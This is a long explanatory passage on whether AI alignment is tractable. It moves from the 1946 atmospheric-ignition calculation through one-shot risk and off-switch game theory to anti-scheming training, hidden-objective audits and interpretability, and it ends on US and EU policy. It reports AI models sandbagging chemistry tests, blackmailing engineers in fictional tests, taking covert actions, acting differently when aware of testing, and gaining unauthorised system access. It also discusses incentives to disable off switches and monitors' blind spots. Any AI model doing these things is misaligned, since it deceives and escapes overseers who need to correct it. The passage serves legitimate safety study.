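The worry was reasonable. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse into magnesium and a helium nucleus, releasing a great deal of energy. Nuclei repel each other, so fusion requires an enormous temperature, but a nuclear fireball is hotter than anything that had existed on Earth before. If the bomb made some of the air hot enough to fuse, the energy released might heat the surrounding air until it fused too, spreading the reaction around the world.

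However, very hot air also loses energy, as its electrons give off radiation when they swerve past nuclei. Most of this radiation escapes because the surrounding air is transparent to it. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation carries it away. Physicists therefore calculated a *safety factor*, the energy lost divided by the energy gained, and the reaction dies out if this ratio is above 1.

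Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the calculation in 1946. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they deliberately assumed a rate that was probably much too high. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. In a passage quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, they called it "disquieting" that the safety factor fell as the temperature rose, to a minimum of about 1.6.

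That margin is thin when the risk is the end of the world, but it applied only at temperatures of around 100 billion degrees and with the exaggerated reaction rate. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that reaching such a temperature would take bombs far larger than any then under consideration. Even with bombs that large, hot electrons would pass more of their energy to light, which would cool the air further.

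The 1946 report came a year after the first test, which went ahead based on earlier calculations. It recommended more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In 1979, physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory ruled out a self-spreading explosion in the Earth's air or oceans under any circumstances. They found that even if the oceans held twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily, igniting them would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

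The physicists couldn't have relied on trial and error here, because nobody would have survived a mistake to learn from it. They could do without it because, as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) points out, they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. When they didn't know a number, they could assume a value worse than the real one was likely to be and still get a reassuring answer.

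With AI, this method works only for weak systems, which can't do much harm whatever their goals are. For a superintelligence, the worst case is that its goals are incompatible with human survival, and no known law puts a reassuring limit on what it could then do. Nobody can calculate a safety factor either, because no equation gives a network's values from its training.

### Only one try

The strongest objection to calling the AI problem tractable is that the first failure of a superintelligence may leave no chance to try again. Engineers who lack a good theory normally build something, see how it fails and build a better one. Yudkowsky wrote in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". He and Soares argue in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from the online supplement to their book, that developers have to align an AI before it is powerful enough to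 kill them, and that the alignment then has to hold afterwards, in conditions where they could never fully test it.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), compares the problem to maintaining a space probe that nobody can reach to repair. The engineers of the Viking 1 lander had designed it to receive new software from Earth so that they could correct mistakes. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could not receive a correction, and the engineers never regained contact. A superintelligence that didn't want people to change its goals might deliberately cut off their means of correcting it.

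Another of his examples is the Mars Observer, which NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience with earlier probes, knew the relevant physics and could test equipment on the ground, but no test had reproduced those eleven months in space.

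Yudkowsky says that experiments on weaker systems won't teach us enough. People often take him to mean that they teach us nothing, which he denies.

One reply is that each new system will be only somewhat more capable than the last, so the first dangerous one will resemble systems that people have already studied. In a passage quoted in the discussion below Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot about alignment from trial and error along the way.

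Weaker systems may also give warning. Sam Marks, quoted in the same discussion, suggests that AI systems may start deceiving people before they are good at it. They may also try to take over too early. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* includes the suggestion that an AI with only a 10% chance of success might try anyway, because it expects developers to build more powerful AIs soon. This fits Tarsney's calculation, in which an agent that expects little from waiting will accept poor odds. Some failures wouldn't involve a bid for power, so people would survive to study them.

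Finally, weaker systems can help check stronger ones. In an approach called *scalable oversight*, each AI that people have good reason to trust helps them test the next, slightly more capable one. Cappelen and colleagues, replying to their critics, note that researchers can estimate how likely the approach is to succeed from how well it has worked so far.

A simple model shows how much these replies could matter. Suppose developers reach superintelligence in ten steps, and at each step their safety methods have a 10% chance of failing. If every failure were fatal, humanity would have a 35% chance of surviving. If people could notice and repair any failure in the first nine steps, only a failure at the last step would be fatal, and the chance of surviving would be 90%.

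MIRI replies that the last step is different, so lessons from the first nine may not carry over. Bensinger and colleagues argue that many of the problems that matter for superintelligence don't appear in systems too weak to be dangerous. If the last step therefore had an 80% chance of failure, humanity would have only a 20% chance of getting through, however well the earlier steps had gone.

A superintelligence may behave differently from weaker systems, partly because it would have opportunities they lack. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who had to judge how his daughters would treat him once they had power, based on how they behaved while he still had it. Yudkowsky similarly argues that you can't learn whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten. Scalable oversight doesn't solve this problem, because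 the trusted system doing the overseeing may miss what a smarter one is hiding.

People may also waste the warnings they get. Bensinger and colleagues note that because the first models to deceive their evaluators do it badly, some observers conclude that the behaviour is harmless. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that nobody can work out in detail what went wrong inside an AI's mind the way investigators might after an ordinary accident. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* considers pandemics, military accidents and cyberattacks caused by AI, and finds it quite plausible that no warning will produce an adequate response.

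The one-try objection is correct that some failures would be irreversible and that good results from weaker systems can't guarantee success. The likelihood of failure depends on how well those results carry over from one system to the next, and neither side has measured this for the step to the first superhuman system. According to Lawfare's review of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares leave several questions open, including what happens before that system exists.

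Even if people get only one try, effort can improve the odds of success. Yudkowsky says some space probes reach their destinations because aerospace engineers are extremely careful. He thinks AI developers are nowhere near that standard and lack the basic understanding to reach it, so he wants them to stop. That is a strong argument against building a superintelligence soon, but it doesn't show that extra work on the problem would be useless.

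### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues ask how humanity might survive AI, whereas most discussions of AI risk focus on how AI might destroy it. The paper starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper describes two ways each could be false. "Destroy" here covers extinction, near-extinction and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not a future in which AI governs and leaves people largely free.

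| Survival story | What happens | Main challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science proves too hard, so nobody builds extremely powerful AI | AI keeps improving and may speed up its own improvement |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | People disagree about the danger, and each developer gains by continuing |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has no goal that leads it to destroy humanity | AI and people will compete for resources and control |
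| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous AI | Every safeguard can fail, and small risks add up |

A technical plateau would have to come early to keep humanity safe. Cappelen and colleagues point out that millions of AI systems with only human-level ability might be dangerous enough if they ran much of the economy and many weapons.

An AI could be aligned in this sense without loving people, for example if it cared only about obscure mathematics or left for outer space. But companies can't sell the services of an AI that has left the planet, so they would build another one. Developers will keep trying until they have systems they can use, and those systems will have to share the Earth with people who want to control them.

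The case against oversight depends heavily on the time period, which in the paper is a few thousand years. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, humanity would have a 95% chance of surviving 50 years but only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000. Imperfect oversight could therefore be very valuable over a few decades, particularly if people used the time to find something better.

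Like Carlsmith, Cappelen and colleagues estimate the danger in steps. They multiply the chances that each story fails if the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of succeeding, the chance of destruction is about 6%. It rises to 66% if each has a 10% chance, and falls to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance. They consider 90% far too optimistic and put the danger at 5% or more. The failures may be linked, since an AI clever enough to fool its trainers is more likely to fool its monitors.

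The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that the list of stories is incomplete, so the method gives only an upper bound on the danger. For instance, there might be many superintelligent systems, with the aligned ones holding the others in check. Cappelen and colleagues accept the objection in principle and are happy to add this story as a fifth, but they doubt that they have left out enough to change the result much.

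Work on one story can also make another less likely. In one of their scenarios, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They want people to be ready to press for a ban when an accident occurs, but they don't recommend causing accidents or letting every accident happen. Allowing the 2030 disaster would certainly kill the people in the city, and it is very uncertain whether a lasting ban would follow.

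The same multiplication shows that extra work can be worth more to a pessimist than to an optimist. Suppose extra work adds ten percentage points to the chance that alignment succeeds. For someone who gives each of the four stories a 50% chance, the danger falls from 6.25% to 5%. For someone who gives each only a 10% chance, it falls from 66% to 58%, a reduction almost six times as large. Pessimists may reasonably doubt that extra work would achieve those ten points, but if it would, they have more reason than optimists to do it.

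## What engineering has achieved

The results of past work partly determine whether more work can raise the odds of alignment by ten percentage points. Russell and his collaborators began with theory, looking for a design that would give a machine a reason to accept correction. AI companies mostly train language models to behave better and then test whether the models do.

### The off-switch game

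In Russell's design, the machine's only aim is to satisfy people's preferences, and it starts out uncertain what those are. It treats what people do, including the orders they give, as evidence of their preferences. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether such a machine would let people switch it off. In the game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, disabling its off switch if necessary, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while a human decides whether to allow it or press the switch. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but only the human knows how good the action would be.

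Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a human who always judges correctly, only a good action goes ahead, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does best by leaving its off switch alone, even without an instruction to obey. It aims to avoid bad actions, and if the human presses the switch, it learns that this one would have been bad.

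People make mistakes, however. If the human judges wrongly at rate *e*, some good actions are blocked and some bad ones get through, and waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

This falls below 2, the value of acting at once, when the human is wrong more than 40% of the time. More generally, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability *p*, and *p* is above one half, waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e* and acting is worth 20*p* − 10. Waiting is better only when

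*e* < 1 − *p*.

The robot defers only while it thinks the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong. A robot that is 99% sure stops deferring once the human's error rate exceeds 1%, and few people judge complicated plans that accurately.

Sometimes this is what people would want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch. But a robot that is 99% sure has the same reason to disable its switch whether it is right or wrong. The protection is therefore weakest when the robot is confidently wrong, which is when people most need the switch.

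The result also depends on the stakes. If a bad action would cost *L* instead of 10, waiting beats acting when

*e* / (1 − *e*) < (1 − *p*)*L* / (10*p*).

With *L* at 500, a robot that is 99% sure should still defer to a human who is wrong up to a third of the time. A machine that realised its plan might kill people would therefore have a strong reason to ask first, even if it thought deaths were very unlikely. This holds only if the machine gives those deaths the same weight that people do, which nobody can verify.

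Real people also make more mistakes about trivial choices than about important ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this by letting the probability that the human approves an action, π(*U*), rise smoothly with the action's value *U*. If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

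Δ = *σ*² · E[π′(*U*)] − |*μ*| · Pr(*C*).

The slope π′ measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's value, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. If the human presses the switch at random, the slope is zero and the robot only loses by waiting. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty, but making the robot less sure than its evidence justifies also makes it less useful to its owner, and more so when it has more actions to choose from.

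Later work generalized the theory. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of human error and any belief the robot might have, and finds that five statistics determine what the robot does. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies humans with limited reasoning ability and confirms that a machine will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain what they want. These results describe the incentives of a machine that already has the right aim and the right kind of uncertainty, but they don't explain how to build one.

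### A machine with other sources of information

In the original game, the robot can learn about the action's value only from the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on where the machine can get information and on how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

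Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that a machine may avoid the switch even when the human is perfectly rational. In their example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

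| Operating system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing gets deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user can't tell which code it has. The user's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about the riskier code for version 2.0, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes runs code without asking its user.

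Garber and colleagues also prove that the AI can always defer without losing anything if the human knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can sometimes make the AI defer less, even though it seems an obvious way to make the AI defer more.

The better a superintelligence understood people's preferences, the less it would gain by asking about them. People would still know some things about their preferences that it didn't, but it would approach the point where it never needed to defer. In the model this is harmless, because the AI shares the human's aims and acts on its own only when that serves them. In practice, it might have misunderstood people in a way that further evidence didn't correct. In Russell's example, a machine that assumed people are perfectly rational might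 watch someone lose at chess and conclude that they wanted to lose. He also worries that a machine could gradually change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

### Building houses in Minecraft

For years researchers tested Russell's approach, now known as *assistance games*, only on toy problems, typically with a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a much larger problem, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. The assistant has to infer the plan from the blocks the person places and removes, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans.

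A standard learning algorithm failed at this because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained a network to predict the plan and the person's next moves, and used those predictions to plan ahead. Working with a simulated person, this assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179.

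Real players rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate that expert. They were particularly impressed by how it responded to correction. If it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

This is good evidence that a machine can act usefully while unsure of its goal, which wasn't obvious beforehand. We can't learn much from it about off switches, because the assistant had no switch to disable and no reason to deceive anyone. Small changes to the set-up can also give the assistant bad incentives. In one variant, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed, and they warn that this could lead it to stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

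The paper only sketches how the method might be used to train language models. One model would play a user with a task in mind, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then have an incentive to ask questions and less incentive to flatter, since fooling the user wouldn't fool the judge. This depends on a reliable judge, and a clever enough assistant might fool the judge too.

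### Training against covert behaviour

Companies have also tried to train good behaviour directly. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, September 2025) describes one of the largest published tests, by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI systems. The researchers tried to stop two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, from taking *covert actions*, which means deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. In one test, o3 found a document saying that developers would not deploy models that did too well at chemistry, and it got some chemistry questions wrong on purpose.

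Researchers wrote a short set of principles that forbade covert actions and required the model to raise conflicts openly. They then trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, rewarding the models for recalling these principles and reasoning about them before acting. They tested the models on 26 evaluations, covering more than 180 situations, that differed from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

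Such a large reduction in unfamiliar situations is encouraging, but it has two possible explanations. Suppose a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and otherwise does so at rate *m*. If it recognises a fraction *r* of the tests, the measured rate is (1 − *r*)*m*. The fall from 13% to 0.4% could mean that *m* fell thirtyfold, or that *m* stayed the same while *r* rose from 0 to 97%.

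Schoen and colleagues found some evidence that the models behaved better because they suspected a test. After training, the models mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they might be in one. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning, and rarer when they added them. The researchers couldn't rule out that awareness of testing accounted for part of the improvement. Some rare but serious failures also remained after training. The improvement is probably real but smaller than thirtyfold, and the experiment can't show how much smaller.

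### Teaching reasons instead of answers

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic wanted training that would improve behaviour in situations it didn't resemble. They used Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models that sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests, and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Their results varied enormously with the training material. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

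| Extra training material | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with careful ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last row, the AI was trained on conversations in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule, and the AI talked the problem through with them. These conversations barely resembled the tests, in which the AI had tools and faced the temptation itself, but training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much material that closely resembled the tests. The quality of the answers mattered most. Claude drafted each answer and rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without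 the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs. In one experiment this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, which could have weakened it.

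The most useful result for judging tractability is that training on scenarios similar to the tests improved the test scores but didn't reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader set of automated audits. Anthropic had released a model trained this way, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first released model trained with the broader methods. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it hides the symptom that would have alerted developers to the problem.

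It is less clear how deeply the better training changed the models. The trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. Even Opus 4.5 did this, which suggests that it hadn't fully taken on the character it was trained to play. The experiments mostly used small and medium-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training reward cheating.

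AI systems can now do some alignment research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and kept improving its scores. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not seen, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each.

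This could make safety research much faster, but only for faults that researchers already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues chose such faults because an objective benchmark would expose an agent's mistakes. An automated researcher's errors could go unnoticed on problems where fallible people have to judge the answer.

### Searching for a planted goal

Testing a model for a hidden goal is harder than measuring flattery, because normally nobody knows the right answer. Researchers get around this by planting a goal in a model and asking people who haven't been told the goal to find it.

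Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such an experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). AI training often uses a *reward model*, a program that scores answers in place of a human judge. The researchers invented 52 quirks for reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, and trained a language model on documents describing them. Further training taught it to exploit some of the quirks and to conceal that it was doing so. It then also exploited quirks it had only read about, so it seemed to have learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models, whatever their quirks.

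Four teams had up to three days to find out what was wrong with a model that had a hidden aim. The three teams that could examine the model's internal numbers and training data all found the aim, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

Anthropic later gave the same task to AI auditors. A single investigation found the planted goal 13% of the time, and a system that pooled many investigations found it 42% of the time. If ten investigations were independent, at least one would succeed 75% of the time, but someone would still have to recognise the right answer among ten reports.

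These experiments show that a hidden aim can leave traces that people can find. They also show how much finding them depends on access, which matters for anyone outside the company who wants to check a model. However, the auditors knew there was something to find, the model wasn't smarter than they were, and they could search the training data for the documents that had created the aim. An aim that emerged by accident might not come from any such documents.

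### Reading a model's internal state

Interpretability researchers examine a network's internal activity, rather than its answers, to find out what it is representing. At each step, this activity is a long list of numbers, *h*. Researchers can run the network on many texts that involve some idea, such as being tested, and on similar texts that don't. They subtract the average activity for the second group from the average for the first and scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction, *w*. The product *w* · *h* then measures how strongly the idea is present in a new text.

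They can also check whether the idea affects behaviour by removing it:

*h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h*)*w*.

If strengthening or weakening a direction in a model's activations changes how the model acts, that direction probably influences its behavior. OpenAI researchers used the same general approach to strengthen and weaken a "toxic persona", but they found directions differently.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked during tests that it seemed to be in one. Before releasing it in 2025, Anthropic's researchers found internal representations connected with being in an artificial situation and suppressed them. In some tests, the model then misbehaved more, so its awareness had been making it look better than it was. But it still misbehaved no more than earlier comparable models, so test awareness explained only part of the improvement. Researchers could not have separated these two effects through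 conversation alone. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind lists this work among the case studies that influenced the current approach of Nanda's team.

A direction that represents being tested may also represent something else, such as fiction, so suppressing it can change behaviour for the wrong reason. The method also requires researchers to know which idea to look for, and they are still far from being able to read a complete list of a network's goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., December 2025) announced that the Google DeepMind team had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks fully, to work directly on practical safety problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic towards research likely to help within 18 months.

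Part of Anthropic's reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down how, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors, the programs that read transcripts for signs of trouble, also have blind spots, and Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes SLEIGHT-Bench, a collection of transcripts written to exploit those of leading monitors. If people can no longer learn much from what a model writes, they will depend more on reading its internal activity, which they can do only in part.

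### Evidence that training falls short

Lindsey says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works at the company that published the most encouraging results about generalisation, and gave this assessment seven months after they came out. The assessment is compatible with those results, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over to very different situations but that the most obvious kind doesn't. But according to Lindsey, developers still can't count on getting training that carries over.

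Incidents in the summer of 2026 support the more pessimistic view. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models could reach the internet because an outside company had misconfigured the test environment. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and took a series of unauthorised actions online. All these models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking because the tests were meant to measure their capabilities.

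Anthropic blames lax security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both faults in reports on earlier models. Developers therefore knew about them before the incidents and hadn't managed to remove them, though nobody knows how many other incidents their training prevented.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seemed "pretty well aligned", but that he was still very worried about future ones.

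### How far the marks of tractability are met

Work on present systems divides clearly into separate problems. Different groups have reduced covert actions, blackmail and flattery, and Kutasov and colleagues found that several of their methods worked better together than alone. The problems may no longer be separate in a much stronger system. If it were concealing an aim, that could explain good results on honesty, flattery and obedience alike, so none of those results would be reassuring.

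Failures have also appeared at small scale. Models that could not yet do much damage blackmailed fictional engineers, and researchers had time to find out why. The break-ins were more serious because the computers were real, but people could still investigate and respond. These results don't show that a superintelligence's faults would appear in weaker systems first, which is the main point in dispute in the one-try objection.

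Measurement is still only partly satisfactory. Tests that developers keep out of training are informative, as the comparison between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 shows, and researchers can test auditors by planting goals in models. But models' awareness of being tested already distorts the results, and Schoen and colleagues couldn't separate its effect from real improvement. A stronger model would probably recognise more tests and write down less of its reasoning, so the measurements could get worse as they became more important. Interpretability is the most promising way to prevent this, but nobody has shown that it would work on a model trying to defeat it.

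Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.5, with its much-improved training, in November. Six months is a quick repair by the standards of most engineering, but TasteVal estimates that the best models double their efficiency at AI research every three months. At that rate, they would become four times as efficient while developers fixed one fault. Automated safety researchers might keep up with faults that have a benchmark, but someone must first discover the fault and work out how to measure it.

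## What policy can do

Developers need to spend more time repairing each model than they do now, but competition discourages them from doing so. Governments could make all developers slow down, or keep unsafe models out of use. Governments have made other dangerous technologies much safer, though the best-known successes had some advantages that AI lacks.

### Aircraft, ozone and nuclear weapons

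According to Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra's *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a drop in risk of about 39 times.

Regulators helped by requiring that each type of failure that would destroy a large airliner happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and that no single fault be able to cause it. They reached this number by a rough calculation. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse than that. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible failures of this kind, so they divided one in ten million by a hundred to get the limit for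 each.

Nobody can directly test whether a system fails only once in a billion hours, since that is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead combine failure rates they can measure. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The method's reliability depends on its assumptions and on the people who check them. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people after a control system acted on false readings from a single sensor. The US regulator had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing's own employees.

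AI companies can investigate failures as airlines do, and some failures have been visible enough to investigate. But nobody knows the failure rate of any part of a neural network, and three copies of one model don't work as independent systems because they share the same faults. Airlines were also able to learn from their crashes, whereas an AI failure could kill most of humanity before anyone learned from it.

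The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with a danger to everyone. Two years earlier, British scientists had reported a hole over Antarctica in the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The treaty at first required rich countries only to halve their production of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals responsible. Its members have since tightened it repeatedly and phased out about 99% of the substances it controls. In a 2022 assessment for the United Nations, scientists expected the Antarctic ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by around 2066.

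Damage to the ozone layer was easy to show on a map, and a few companies made most of the chemicals responsible. DuPont alone made about a quarter of them and could expect to sell the substitutes. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and its members paid poorer countries to switch. Cheating could also be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018 researchers noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

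AI has even fewer essential suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. But a training run leaves no trace in the atmosphere, and a machine that can do everything has no obvious substitute. Narrower systems might provide many of the benefits, such as new medicines, but a company that sold only such systems would give up most of the market it hopes for.

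Nuclear policy aimed to stop the weapons from spreading. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them during the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make, and inspectors can measure how much of them a country has. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. Countries that agreed not to build bombs got help with civilian nuclear power, and many also had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. The system has had serious failures. Iraq ran a secret programme while inspectors visited the sites it had declared, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

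Chips are the closest thing AI has to plutonium, but counting them shows only how much computing a country can do. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead. More fundamentally, the countries and companies leading the race to superintelligence would have to restrain themselves, whereas the nuclear non-proliferation treaty let the five countries that already had the bomb keep it and restrained everyone else.

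### Access before release

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Commerce Department evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order tells agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the models with other trusted partners.

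All of this is voluntary, and the order says that it does not authorise a licensing requirement. Just Security noted that the president would need a statute to create one. Ten days after the order, however, the Commerce Department used its existing power to impose export controls. Brennan Center (2026) described the result as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. The public lost access to that model and to Anthropic's stronger Mythos model until 1 July.

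OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it instead released the model to a small group of partners on 26 June, and the administration approved a broad launch about two weeks later. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no company can now regard the process as voluntary. That seems right, and it means Washington can delay a release, at least by a few weeks.

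Outsiders can't judge how well the government uses this power, because the administration finished the framework in August without publishing it. A coalition asked for its release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), and in October Conner was still asking which models it covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, says secrecy would allow an administration, for example, to name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, with early access to the best models, and refuse the Democrats.

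The framework also wasn't designed for the danger in the fourth premise. The order's test measures whether a model can hack, so a model with average hacking skills and terrible values would pass. The test also applies when a company wants to share a model, but the company can use its strongest models internally for months before then.

A second agreement, which the heads of leading AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September, covers more of the problem but is also voluntary. It provides for independent audits and for protections against models getting into systems they shouldn't, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the commitments binding.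 Until it does, "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" is a fair summary (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### Europe's law

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but in July 2026 the EU postponed a large part of it. The duties on high-risk systems now take effect on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties mostly concern uses such as hiring and medical devices, so the delay matters a good deal to job applicants but has very little effect on the risk of losing control of a superintelligence.

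The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must assess and reduce such risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice that accompanies the Act lists loss of control among these risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

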